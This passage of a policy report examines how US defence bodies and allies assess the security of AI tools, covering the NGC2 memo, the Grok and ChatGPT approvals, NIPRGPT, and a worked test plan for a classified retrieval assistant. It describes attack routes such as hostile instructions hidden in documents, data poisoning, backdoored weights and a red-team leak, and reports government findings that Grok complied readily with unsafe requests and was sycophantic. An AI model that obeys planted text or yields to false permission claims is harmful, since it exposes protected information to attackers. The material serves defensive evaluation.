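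Section 6602 has the same omission. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), agencies must track the same nine qualities in the AI they use, except that performance is the general heading. They must also promote the sharing of common systems, including code and model weights where practical. Sharing saves money and lets more people look for faults, but a backdoor in shared weights would reach every agency that used them.

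Section 1513 deals with the companies that supply AI. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the strictest requirements for them should provide protection similar to that of national security systems. The framework should build on existing programmes where feasible, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how contractors protect sensitive unclassified information. But in July 2026 the Pentagon halted plans to require certification by outside assessors and kept self-assessment, according to Wakeman's *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (2026). By late October its task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, Federal News Network reports in *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). An AI framework that relied on CMMC in its present form would have strict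 requirements but fairly weak checks on whether companies met them.

A Senate bill would give officials more evidence from suppliers after approval. The bill, described in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), covers companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to report serious incidents, such as stolen model weights, within 72 hours, and important vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days. They would also have to certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate. An authorising official could use an incident or vulnerability report to suspend a tool before the next annual review. However, the bill would not cover a small company whose model handled very sensitive data under a contract worth less than $100 million.

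In August 2025 NIST proposed AI *overlays*, which are ready-made adjustments to its catalogue of security controls for particular kinds of AI system. It planned separate overlays for generative AI assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. The agent overlays could cover software that fits poorly into the Pentagon's two categories.

The NSA and partner agencies published advice on AI data security in May 2025, including using digital signatures to detect changes to data. Section 6601 of the FY2026 NDAA now requires the NSA to produce guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states. This guidance may be classified or unclassified (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601*, 2025), so some of it may never be public.

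### How allies decide

Britain moved away from separate security accreditation in 2023. Under the Ministry of Defence's Secure by Design policy, the senior person responsible for a project is accountable for its security throughout its life, rather than relying on an accreditor to sign it off near the end. JSP 936, the ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, adds requirements for AI projects and makes senior officers answerable for the responsible use of AI. These rules make it harder for a project team to treat security as another office's job. But the person who accepts the risk may also be under pressure to deliver the tool, whereas an American authorising official has a separate role from the project manager.

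Australia follows the American model more closely. The six steps in its Information Security Manual, from defining a system to monitoring it, draw on the NIST framework. An organisation's chief information security officer can usually authorise its systems classified up to secret, while top secret systems need approval from the head of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, or a delegate. This lets one office compare the most sensitive AI tools and apply a consistent standard, but relying on a small group of experts could delay approvals.

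NATO requires security accreditation for systems that handle its classified information. Member states generally accredit their own systems, and NATO authorities accredit the alliance's. NATO's 2021 AI strategy sets out principles such as reliability and traceability, but it does not specify an acceptable leak rate.

One country's approval can't provide all the evidence needed for an AI tool shared between allies. If the tool summarised reports from four allies, the summary would have to respect the release limits each country had set. An American test with American documents wouldn't show whether the tool could do that.

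## What have assessments of real defence systems found?

Detailed security assessments of military AI tools rarely become public. The best-documented American cases became known through a leaked memo, unnamed officials, a lawsuit and press releases. These cases show what kinds of fault assessors found and what officials did next, but they can't show how often assessors find serious faults, because a clean assessment is unlikely to leak and officials seldom announce that they have rejected a tool.

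### NGC2: everyone could see everything

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the US Army's new data platform for running a battle. It brings together information from soldiers, sensors and vehicles and supplies it to the applications commanders use. It also hosts AI models, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*, so its access rules affect what those models can reach. Anduril, which makes drones and military software, won a $100 million contract in 2025 to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. Eight weeks later, Anduril said the prototype was working in a field test.

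Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's authorising official for a prototype battlefield communication system from Anduril and Palantir, assessed its security in an internal memo dated 5 September 2025, which Reuters describes in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, carried by BNN Bloomberg. "We cannot control who sees what," Chiulli wrote. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or duties, and the system did not log what users did. It also ran third-party applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity code flaws, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because an adversary could gain lasting, undetected access.

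The 200 vulnerabilities are weaker evidence than the 25 flaws because nobody had yet sorted through them, and automated scanners often report duplicates or problems that an attacker could never reach.

The lack of access limits was probably the most serious fault because it made all the others worse. Suppose 1,000 soldiers have accounts, and each account independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being compromised by an enemy during a year. The enemy would then have a 63% chance of getting into at least one, and on the system Chiulli described, one would be enough to expose everything. Without logs, investigators couldn't work out what the enemy had read, so they would have to assume it had read everything.

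Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that its engineers had already dealt with the problems in the normal course of development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process that had helped the Army rank and reduce its vulnerabilities.

These replies don't necessarily contradict the memo. Palantir's software could be free of flaws and still show every file to every user if the people who assembled the system gave everyone full permissions. Anduril's explanation is plausible too, since engineers often add access rules late in a prototype's development. But neither the companies nor the Army published a new assessment showing that the faults had been fixed.

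The Army went ahead with the system, and in March 2026 it awarded Anduril a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion that covers NGC2 among other work. In June it chose Anduril, with Palantir as a partner, to lead the common data layer, the part of NGC2 that both of the Army divisions testing the system will share. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) says the choice drew on ten months of exercises. In one, held in Colorado in May, soldiers had to keep fighting through cyber and electronic attacks modelled on real threats. The Army did not say whether the attackers got in, or whether a user could still open data meant for someone else.

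Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* reports from a later exercise in the Mojave Desert, by which time NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers. Joe Welch, who oversees the Army's command-and-control modernisation, said that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. Army Cyber Command had also assessed the system's defences over the previous year. In recent testing, monitoring tools detected one application behaving oddly and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether an attacker had compromised it. Officials didn't tell Axios what the investigators found.

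Those reviews address Chiulli's complaint about unassessed software, at least if staff carry them out as Welch described. The application's isolation shows that someone now monitors what the software does, which is useful, but it does not record which files each soldier opened. None of the officials told Axios whether the system now limits what each user can see. The Army may well have fixed this, and it could check quickly with a paired-user test.

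Another change makes those limits more important. Soldiers had been typing long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles, so commanders pushed the suppliers to let them log in once. This is sensible, because people who can't log in tend to look for ways around security. But an enemy who captures a tablet after its owner has logged in may be able to see whatever the owner could, unless other safeguards detect that someone else is using it.

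The exercise also unintentionally tested availability. Some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of NGC2 because of poor connections. Others had kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their tablets.

### Grok: early warnings and a later approval

Several government teams raised concerns about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, before the Pentagon approved it for classified work. Most of what the public knows about their findings comes from The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), which relies heavily on unnamed sources.

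| Who looked at Grok | Reported finding | Basis for the report |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA), November 2024 | Particular security concerns that other models, including Claude, did not raise | Unnamed people familiar with a classified review |
| Chief Digital and AI Office, under President Biden | Sources of training data hard to trace; weak safeguards; too little red-teaming by xAI | Unnamed people |
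| The Pentagon's responsible AI team | Safety problems; doubts about whether Grok met government ethics standards | Internal memos that the Journal describes |
| General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies | "A broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" | The Journal quotes GSA's report |
| People who reviewed Grok in government | More susceptible than other models to data poisoning | The same people, unnamed |

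The NSA's review is the most authoritative but the hardest to use, because nobody has said publicly what the concerns were. It was also 15 months old when the Pentagon approved Grok for classified use, and xAI had released new models in the meantime. Only another test could show whether the concerns still apply to the newer models.

The claim about data poisoning is more recent, but the Journal doesn't explain whether the testers corrupted Grok's training data or the documents it reads while answering. If the weakness is in training, a buyer has to rely on xAI to protect the training data. If Grok relies too readily on false documents, the buyer can reduce the risk by controlling what goes into the document store.

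GSA's finding concerns Grok without added safeguards, so it may not apply to a military version with its own filters. Wilkins reports in *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk’s Erratic and Sycophantic Grok Being Deployed* that GSA also considered Grok too sycophantic and too easy to manipulate. Sycophancy can be a security problem because a model that tends to agree with users might accept a false claim to have permission.

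GSA's actions were inconsistent. Unnamed people told the Journal that GSA kept Grok off USAi, its testing site for federal staff, largely because of safety concerns, even though officials had orders to put xAI's logo there. Yet GSA had an agreement that offered Grok 4 to federal agencies until March 2027. Josh Gruenbaum, the GSA official in charge of federal purchasing, said the agency had reviewed Grok rigorously and followed its established procedures.

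However, unnamed officials told the Journal that Grok was good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. This may be the same trait that worried GSA, because a model that readily plays an enemy commander may also readily comply with requests it should refuse.

Matthew Johnson, who led the responsible AI team, left the Pentagon in February 2026. People familiar with his departure said he left partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. When the Journal asked him about his departure, he pointed to a farewell post that praised his team and said it had faced "impossible situations". xAI did not respond to the Journal's questions. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department was excited to have xAI on board, but his published statement did not address the findings.

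The Pentagon had a strong reason to want another supplier. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude was then the only model on the military's most sensitive systems, and the department was threatening to drop it over contract terms. xAI had accepted the terms that Anthropic refused. On 23 February an unnamed defence official confirmed to Axios that xAI had signed an agreement for classified use. The opening of the Journal's article, reproduced in GigaLaw's *Federal Agency Officials Warn About Safety for Grok Chatbot*, says officials' warnings about Grok's safety came before that decision.

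In a letter of 9 February, six senators asked the Pentagon whether it had compared Grok thoroughly with other models, and whether outsiders, including xAI's new owner SpaceX, would have access to military users' questions, the answers or the logs (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). In a March letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked for a copy of the agreement, an account of how the department had dealt with the NSA's and GSA's concerns, and details of any test and evaluation. She pointed out that hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations had turned up in Google searches in 2025. The senators asked for replies by 2 March and 30 March respectively, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a reply to either letter.

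The next substantial evidence came from a lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, over air pollution from the gas turbines that power one of xAI's data centres. In June, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave a sworn statement supporting the government's effort to have the case dismissed. The Debrief (2026) quotes him as saying that a version of Grok called the Grok Gov Model was running in Maven, where it supported targeting, intelligence and other missions. He also described xAI as one of only three providers able to sustain critical operations on secret and top secret networks.

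Stanley wrote that Maven had enabled US forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran, and he called this a testament to the efficiency that Grok made possible. The Debrief claims that Grok fired the missiles, but the quoted statement doesn't support this, and eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* notes that the filing did not describe Grok as independent. The role Stanley described is also uncertain. The war began in February, but after Warren's letter in March, an unnamed senior official said that Grok was not yet active on classified systems, according to The Mainstream's *Warren questions Pentagon over xAI Grok access to classified systems*. If the 96 hours fell at the start of the war, Maven probably relied mostly on another model.

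Stanley's statement is good evidence that the military used Grok for serious work, because he made it under oath and was in a position to know. It is much weaker evidence that Grok was secure, because he was explaining why the department needed xAI, and the passages The Debrief quotes include no test results.

Grok took longer to reach GenAI.mil, which is only for unclassified work. The Department of War signed an agreement with xAI in December 2025, according to its *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. In January, Air University quoted Hegseth as saying that Grok would go live later that month, but it did not go live until 31 August. In February, Axios had listed Grok among the models already available on unclassified systems, but Tucker reported on the day of the launch that the department had announced no formal deployment until then. Axios may have been counting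 a limited trial.

In its launch announcement, the Department of War said Grok was accredited at Impact Level 5, but it gave no test results and did not explain the seven-month delay. Security testers might have found problems that xAI had to fix, or engineers might have needed time to build a separate government version. Either way, it is odd that Grok was apparently being used to help plan air strikes at least two months before most defence staff could use it for routine work such as writing supply reports.

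In September, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that Maven's users had found Grok "way faster" than Claude and ChatGPT. He didn't compare the models' security in his published remarks.

### ChatGPT: months of testing and no published results

ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil on the same day as Grok. Work on the military version began in February 2026. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform* reports that in June an OpenAI official expected it to launch in early July, once the department had certified it. It launched almost two months later than the official expected.

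The fullest public description of the tests comes from a former defence official who had worked on such tests and who, speaking anonymously to Tucker, called the process "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) builds the environment where the model will run. The team has to find enough computing power, record each user's security conditions, gather the data the model will use and anticipate what people will ask. Meanwhile, the NSA looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

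This suggests that the testers examined the whole tool, not just the model. However, the official was describing how the department prepares any advanced model for GenAI.mil, and may not have worked on ChatGPT. The Department of War announced only that ChatGPT was accredited at Impact Level 5. It has not published how many attacks the testers tried, what access they had, how many attacks succeeded or what OpenAI changed as a result. "Months of testing" could mean months of determined attacks, or a few weeks of attacks and then a long wait for paperwork.

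OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) states that information on the platform stays within the government environment and that the company doesn't use it to train its public or commercial models. If OpenAI keeps both promises, information a soldier enters shouldn't appear in ChatGPT's answers to the public. But the promises don't cover leaks between users of the platform, who include most of the armed forces.

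The Navy seems to want more protection than the accreditation provides. Military Times (2026) reports that Navy guidance allows controlled unclassified information on GenAI.mil but bans personally identifiable information and protected health information. Such a ban depends on users remembering it, unless the software blocks the forbidden data.

The Department of War has nevertheless told staff that Level 5 certification makes the platform's tools "secure for operational use", although the level applies only to the cloud service that hosts them. The same announcement advertises that GenAI.mil's version of Gemini checks its answers against Google Search. This may make the answers more accurate, but it also exposes the model to web pages that anyone could have written. The department has published no figures on how well Gemini resists hostile instructions in such pages.

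Officials have been more forthcoming about performance. They told Congress in May that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using GenAI.mil, had taken six weeks to produce a complete operations order for an exercise. A much larger staff would normally take six to nine months. An operations order combines details about units, routes and supplies that can be more sensitive together than separately, so officials should check it for compilation.

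### NIPRGPT: approved by one service and blocked by another

Before GenAI.mil, the Air Force ran its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, for unclassified work. It had an authorisation to operate (ATO) at Impact Level 5. In its July 2025 user guide, the Department of the Air Force said that independent assessors had checked the system against the required security controls and that a certified military red team had carried out "extensive tests" on the infrastructure and the language models. NIPRGPT had no access to systems outside authorised boundaries, and DISA provided monitoring and incident response.

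The guide gives a better idea of what the Air Force assessed than anything published about ChatGPT. It confirms that attackers tried to break the models as well as the servers, but not what they achieved. The Air Force treats the system's architecture and accreditation details as controlled information, with good reason, since a list of successful attacks would help an enemy. But it could have published the number of attempts, the length of the test and the share of serious findings it had fixed without revealing how any attack worked.

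As well as relying on tests, the Air Force banned classified information, export-controlled data, and personal and medical records from the system. These bans limited the harm a leak could do, provided users obeyed them.

In April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT on its own networks, citing concerns about cybersecurity and data governance. The services could reasonably reach different decisions, because the Army would have been sending its soldiers' data to a system the Air Force controlled. Even a secure tool can leave commanders unsure who holds their soldiers' data and for how long. The Army doesn't seem to have published any test in which NIPRGPT leaked information, and the Air Force didn't publish the evidence behind its approval, so outsiders can't judge which of them was right.

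The dispute soon stopped mattering. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that NIPRGPT would shut down on 31 December 2025 because GenAI.mil was replacing it. The magazine did not attribute the shutdown to a security failure.

### Old faults and new ones

A security assessor would have recognised the NGC2 faults decades ago, but most of the concerns about Grok apply only to AI. The table sorts the reported faults by whether ordinary software can also have them.

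| Fault | Where | Possible without AI? | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any user can open all data | NGC2 | Yes | Check each user's permissions |
| No record of users' actions | NGC2 | Yes | Log each request under the user's name |
| Unassessed third-party software | NGC2 | Yes | Review and scan it before use |
| Private conversations in search results | Public version of Grok | Yes | Change how the website shares and publishes chats |
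| Ready compliance with unsafe requests | Grok | No | Further training and filters |
| Susceptibility to data poisoning | Grok | Yes, but AI adds new forms | Control training data and stored documents |
| Training data that is hard to trace | Grok | No | Better records from the supplier |

Ordinary faults, such as a broken permission, are easier to confirm and fix than a model's tendency to comply with unsafe requests. Anyone with two test accounts can check whether a permission works, and a programmer can correct the rule if it doesn't. The tendency to comply can only be measured as a rate over many trials, and further training may lower that rate but is unlikely to bring it to zero.

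AI can make an ordinary access fault much more harmful. On the NGC2 prototype that Chiulli described, a language model with a curious soldier's permissions could have searched everything and summarised the results in a minute. A project that plans to add such a model therefore needs to fix its access rules first.

Nobody has reported that an outsider used prompt injection against any of these four systems. This is weak evidence that they resist it, because the published accounts give no attack success rates and NGC2 could not record what its users did when Chiulli assessed it.

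### Did adverse findings change the decisions?

The warnings about Grok had an effect at first. Under President Biden, the Chief Digital and AI Office declined to use it, and unnamed people told the Journal that the NSA's review deterred other parts of the Pentagon from doing so. The Pentagon then awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 and agreed to classified use seven months later. It may have made xAI fix the problems first, or may have decided that the benefits outweighed them, but it has not said publicly that it did either.

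The memo seems to have affected the repairs to NGC2 but not the Army's decision to continue with it. The Army now reviews software that it had previously let in unassessed, and Garciga said the memo helped to reduce vulnerabilities. Continuing was reasonable in itself, because a prototype is the right stage to find such faults, but whether it was safe depends on whether soldiers can still open one another's data.

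The Army's refusal of NIPRGPT is the clearest case of a security concern leading to a ban, though it affected only one military service. No adverse findings about ChatGPT are public. Its late launch may mean that testers required fixes, but software projects run late for many other reasons.

Time pressure probably influenced the later decisions. An unnamed official told Vincent on the day of the Grok and ChatGPT launches that the department was "moving at wartime speed". Rejecting a model is also harder when there are few alternatives, because an official who turned down one of three would leave commanders with two. Stanley attributes the small number of providers on classified networks to the "enormous resources" that initial certification requires.

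The Pentagon has shown that it can remove a model even when doing so is difficult. It moved about 90% of its classified work off Claude in a little over six months, and was at war for part of that time. But it did so because of a dispute over contract terms, and the government conceded in court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than comparable AI models.

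## What would a complete evaluation involve?

No public document explains from start to finish how to test a defence AI tool for leaks, corrupted information and loss of service. The DoD tailoring guide says there is currently "no one-size-fits-all answer" about which cybersecurity criteria are sufficient. The assessment framework that Congress ordered isn't due until June 2027.

*Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) is the nearest thing to a complete plan for how security and intelligence bodies should judge AI from outside suppliers. Drawing partly on interviews with 28 people in government, industry and academia, Powell and Oswald explain what evidence to collect and who should review it, but say the technical side needs more work, especially on security. The process described here therefore combines several sources. Its order mostly follows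 the DoD guide, its treatment of suppliers comes from Powell and Oswald, and its tests come from research on leaks, hostile text and backdoors.

An invented example shows how the steps fit together. A joint headquarters has a retrieval assistant for logistics on its secret network and wants to add documents from three compartments: submarine visits, special forces landings, and a private agreement to use a neutral country's port. Forty analysts would use the assistant. They could save its answers, but it can't send messages or take other actions.

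### Before any testing

The team starts by writing down what the tool is for and drawing its system boundary. The DoD guide bases authorisation on this boundary. This tool answers planners' questions about ports, and its boundary contains the model, the index, the caches, the logs and the software that splits documents into passages. The directory of users' permissions lies outside, but a mistake there would defeat the filter, so the testers must check it too. Because the tool's purpose is narrow, the team can skip tests of unrelated abilities, such as translating Korean.

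Next, the team lists every source of documents and every set of permissions. A user may have access to any combination of the three compartments, so there are eight access profiles, from a clerk with none to an officer with all three. At this headquarters, 12 of the 40 analysts have access to all three. Under the guide, project and data owners define access policies and grant permissions, so they should confirm the team's list.

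The team then names the likely adversaries. The guide takes many of its threats from ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI. For the logistics tool, the team might name an analyst who is curious about a compartment, a foreign service that can get a document into the store, an administrator who copies the index, and an employee of the supplier.

A complete evaluation also needs a list of unacceptable outcomes, each specific enough for a tester to tell whether it has happened. For example, "an analyst outside the submarine compartment learns the date or place of a visit" is much better than "exposure of sensitive data", which is too vague. The first wording also covers paraphrases and revealing refusals, as well as copied text.

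The pass criteria come before the tests. The DoD guide advises developers to work out with the authorising official exactly what each checkpoint must confirm before a model moves to the next stage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* goes further and proposes standard safety thresholds for procurement. In the example, the official and the data owners agree on three main criteria:

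- No forbidden canary reaches the model's input or an answer.
- The tool answers at least 90% of permitted questions correctly.
- The results rule out, with 95% confidence, an average of more than one leak in the first 90 days.

The last step before testing is to examine the supplier's evidence. Powell and Oswald want the supplier and customer to fill in a *system card* together. The card would cover the system's mission and legal compliance, its supply chain, its performance and security, ethical questions, and anything that needs checking again later. The customer would also keep a list of approved test methods, so a supplier couldn't count a few informal attacks as a red-team exercise. Contract clauses would require suppliers to disclose more than they otherwise might.

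A British government summary, also called *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, notes that the plan needs staff with many kinds of expertise and depends on suppliers who may be reluctant to share information. But even a blank space on the card is useful, because if the supplier won't say who can change the model's weights, the official can record that as an unresolved risk and restrict the tool accordingly. Powell and Oswald expect the customer to collect all the evidence itself if it has no relationship with the company the model comes from.

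### Matching tests to exposure routes

The testers build an isolated copy of the tool with the same model, settings and permission rules, and fill it with invented documents. Because the documents are invented, a leak harms nobody, the testers know the right answer to every question, and experts without access to the real compartments can take part.

Invented documents tend to be tidier than real ones, which is their main weakness. A real store contains crooked scans, spreadsheets with hidden columns and reports with missing labels. A copy of the store made from invented documents needs all of these, because the software is most likely to lose a label when it handles a messy document.

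The table gives a test for each of the main ways in which information could leak, become corrupted or become unavailable.

| Exposure route | Test | Measure | Stop and repair if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search ignores need-to-know | Ask about canaries from accounts with and without access | Share of forbidden attempts in which a canary reaches the model or the user | Any canary does |
| Harmless documents add up to a secret | Ask about sets that imply an invented secret, and about ordinary sets | Secrets stated without a warning; ordinary summaries blocked | The tool states a secret that officials listed in advance |
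| Hostile text in a document | Let a red team plant documents and revise them after each failure | Success rate for each goal, on one attempt and after many | The text causes an unapproved action or release |
| False information in a document | Alter some sources and repeat the same questions | Fall in accuracy; errors that analysts miss | Analysts accept an error that could endanger people |
| Memorised training data | Plant canaries before fine-tuning | Exposure, compared with canaries left out of training | A user without access can extract one |
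| Index, caches, logs and backups | Ask staff to remove a planted report, then restore a backup | Copies left, and time taken | Any copy remains after the deadline |
| Supplier's fault reports | Trigger faults and inspect outgoing data | Canaries in that data | Any canary leaves without approval |
| Altered or backdoored model | Compare file hashes; vary dates and user names | Mismatches and unexplained actions | Either occurs |
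| Loss of service | Switch off the index during an exercise | Time until staff can work again | It exceeds the limit for the mission |

A project can drop rows that don't apply. For example, the headquarters doesn't need the test for memorised training data, because nobody has fine-tuned the logistics tool's model on restricted documents.

A stopping condition ends only the current test. The engineers repair the fault, and the testers restart that test with new canaries. If they reused the old ones, the tool would eventually pass because the engineers had adjusted it to those particular documents.

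### Three thousand chances to leak

The testers write 150 canary documents, 50 for each compartment. Four of the eight access profiles include any given compartment, so each canary is forbidden to the other four, which makes 600 forbidden pairs of a document and a profile. For each pair, a script submits five queries, ranging from a direct question about the planted fact to a general request for a summary, which gives 3,000 forbidden attempts. It also submits the same queries from the four profiles that may read each canary, which gives 3,000 permitted attempts on the same set-up.

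The forbidden attempts are spread unevenly across the profiles. The profile with no compartments accounts for 750, the three profiles with one compartment account for 1,500 in total, and the three with two compartments account for 750 in total. The profile with all three compartments accounts for none because nothing is forbidden to it.

In the first run, a canary reaches the model's input in 40 of the forbidden attempts. None of the 40 answers reveals it, so testers who read only the answers would have recorded a perfect score. All 40 failures involve two scanned reports about the neutral port. The software lost the reports' labels when it split them into passages, so the filter let them through for all four forbidden profiles and all five phrasings.

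The test stops there, and the engineers change the filter to withhold any passage without a label. The testers then write 150 new canaries and repeat all 6,000 attempts. This time no forbidden passage reaches the model. The tool answers 2,790 (93%) of the permitted questions correctly, down from 2,830 (94%) before the repair but still above the 90% criterion. The drop is probably because the filter now hides unlabelled passages from everyone, including people who may read them.

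By the rule of three, 3,000 attempts without a leak put the leak rate below about 0.1%, but only if the attempts are independent. The first run was a strong sign that they aren't, because 40 failures came from two faulty documents. If a label either works for everyone or fails for everyone, the 3,000 attempts amount to only 150 observations, one per document, and the upper limit rises to 2%. The limit could be higher still if documents imported by the same software tend to fail together.

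The access rules are less of a worry because three compartments with four excluded profiles each make only 12 combinations, and the script tried each one many times. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about how the software labels documents the testers didn't think to imitate.

The difference between a leak rate of 0.1% and one of 2% decides whether the tool passes. If 40 analysts each ask 30 questions a day, they will ask 72,000 in the 60 or so working days of a 90-day period. Suppose 1% of those questions, or 720, would bring up forbidden material if the filter failed. If the filter failed on 0.1% of those 720, there would be an average of 0.7 leaks, which is within the third criterion. If it failed on 2%, there would be about 14, which is over the limit.

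The official should use the 2% figure, because questions about the same document failed together in the first run. To bring the limit down to one leak in 720 questions, the testers would need to test about 2,160 different documents and find no leaks. A script could write that many, but if it used only a few templates, documents from the same template would probably fail together.

### The red team and the analysts

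A fixed script can't react to what it finds, so a red team now attacks the same copy. Three testers spend three weeks using ordinary accounts, and they can change their approach whenever the tool refuses a request. One of the nine methods they try works. An analyst with access to the submarine compartment asks for a summary and saves it in a shared folder. The index then adds the summary under the folder's label, so people outside the compartment can find it. The canary script missed this leak because it never saved an answer.

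The engineers stop the index from reading saved answers. The red team confirms the fix works and spends two more days trying to get around it.

People who do the real job then need to try the tool, because they know which errors matter and which ones a colleague would believe. In the Pentagon's exercise on AI for military medicine, for example, participants including clinicians and health care analysts compared three popular language models, according to the Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025).

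For the logistics tool, 12 analysts spend two days planning an imaginary operation with invented reports. The testers have altered some harbour surveys, and the tool repeats ten false depths. The analysts catch seven by checking a chart but put the other three into their plans, which meets a stopping condition. Any tool would find it hard to detect one wrong number in a genuine-looking survey, so although better software might help, the official narrows the permitted use instead. Planners must now take depths from official charts and may use the tool only to find the relevant survey. The testers repeat the exercise under the new rule, and no false depth gets into a plan.

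### Stating the risk and deciding

The testers now have to describe the residual risk in words a commander can use, not just list severity scores. They might report that the results can't rule out an average of 14 leaks in 90 days if all 40 analysts use the tool. They would add that three people found no working method in the two days after the last repair, and that nobody has tested what a malicious administrator could do.

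The official gives the tool a 90-day authorisation to operate (ATO) with conditions. Only the 12 analysts with access to all three compartments may use the new version. They have no forbidden pairs, so the fault that worries the testers can't show them anything from the three compartments that they aren't allowed to read. The other 28 analysts keep using the old version, which has no compartmented documents, while the testers build the larger set of canaries.

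This decision fits the evidence much better than a plain yes or no. Its drawback is that the 12 analysts can see more than anyone else, so a thief would gain most from one of their accounts. The official therefore also limits each account to 100 questions a day and requires an alert when someone reaches the limit.

### Monitoring, re-testing and disposal

Some canaries should stay in the live store after approval. Each night, a script can use test accounts to ask 100 forbidden questions, so staff will learn of a broken filter the next morning. The DoD guide warns that an attacker may flood a system with queries to make monitoring more expensive. Alerts about canaries should therefore go to a separate queue, so that staff don't miss them among the other alerts.

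Staff also need to practise switching the model off. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) identifies reliability and *governability* as the two principles behind existing assurance frameworks. Governability means that people can disengage or deactivate a model that behaves in unintended ways. In a drill, staff would disconnect the logistics tool's model, return to the last approved version and time how long it took. The DoD guide notes that returning to an earlier version is easier with software containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run.

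The guide recommends that teams decide on the conditions for retraining a model before the model goes into operation. They should also set the conditions for re-testing in advance, because a team that has just received a better model will be tempted to call the change minor.

| Change | Tests to repeat | Evidence that usually still holds |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the model | Canaries, compilation, hostile text, backdoors and performance | Checks on servers and backups |
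| New standing instructions or filter settings | Canaries, compilation, hostile text and performance | Supplier's evidence and backdoor scans |
| New compartment or type of document | Canaries, compilation and removal | Backdoor scans |
| New group of users | Canaries for their profiles, and compilation | Backdoor scans and removal tests |
| New connection or permission to act | Hostile text, with a red team that tries to misuse the new ability | Backdoor scans and removal tests |
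| New embedding model or splitting software | Canaries, performance and removal | Backdoor scans of the main model |
| Leak, or a newly published attack | Every test that should have detected it | Tests of parts that the fault didn't affect |

New documents may be the most frequent reason to repeat an evaluation. In a January 2026 strategy memo, the Department of War (2026) authorised its Chief Digital and AI Office to direct the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose, consistent with security guidelines. Anyone who refuses a request from that office must justify the refusal within seven days. A tool's document store could therefore grow substantially between annual reviews.

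A change of supplier needs the most evaluation work, because both the model and the supplier's evidence are new. When classified work moved away from Anthropic, each tool that changed models should have gone through a full round of tests, but the Pentagon hasn't published any results.

When the headquarters retires the tool, it must also close the test accounts and delete the canaries created for the evaluation. An attacker could use a test account that can read every compartment, and a planner could mistake a canary, such as the phone number of an invented harbour master, for real information.

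### Who should do the testing?

The supplier knows the model best. It can examine training data and weights that the customer never sees, and it can fix the problems it finds. But it profits from a good result, and it usually can't see the documents that the tool will search. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Pentagon to move beyond vendor-led evaluations and run its own.

The headquarters, as the operator, knows what analysts ask and which facts would do the most harm if disclosed. However, it has usually asked for the tool and wants to start using it. Its staff may also share the assumptions of the people who wrote the access rules.

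An independent government team avoids both conflicts, and the government already has some of the expertise. In May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. It also says that the agreements support testing in classified environments. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

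The National Security Agency (NSA) has a key role in a newer voluntary programme for testing models. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies are participating. The White House finalised the programme's framework on 3 August but didn't release the document or its metrics, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

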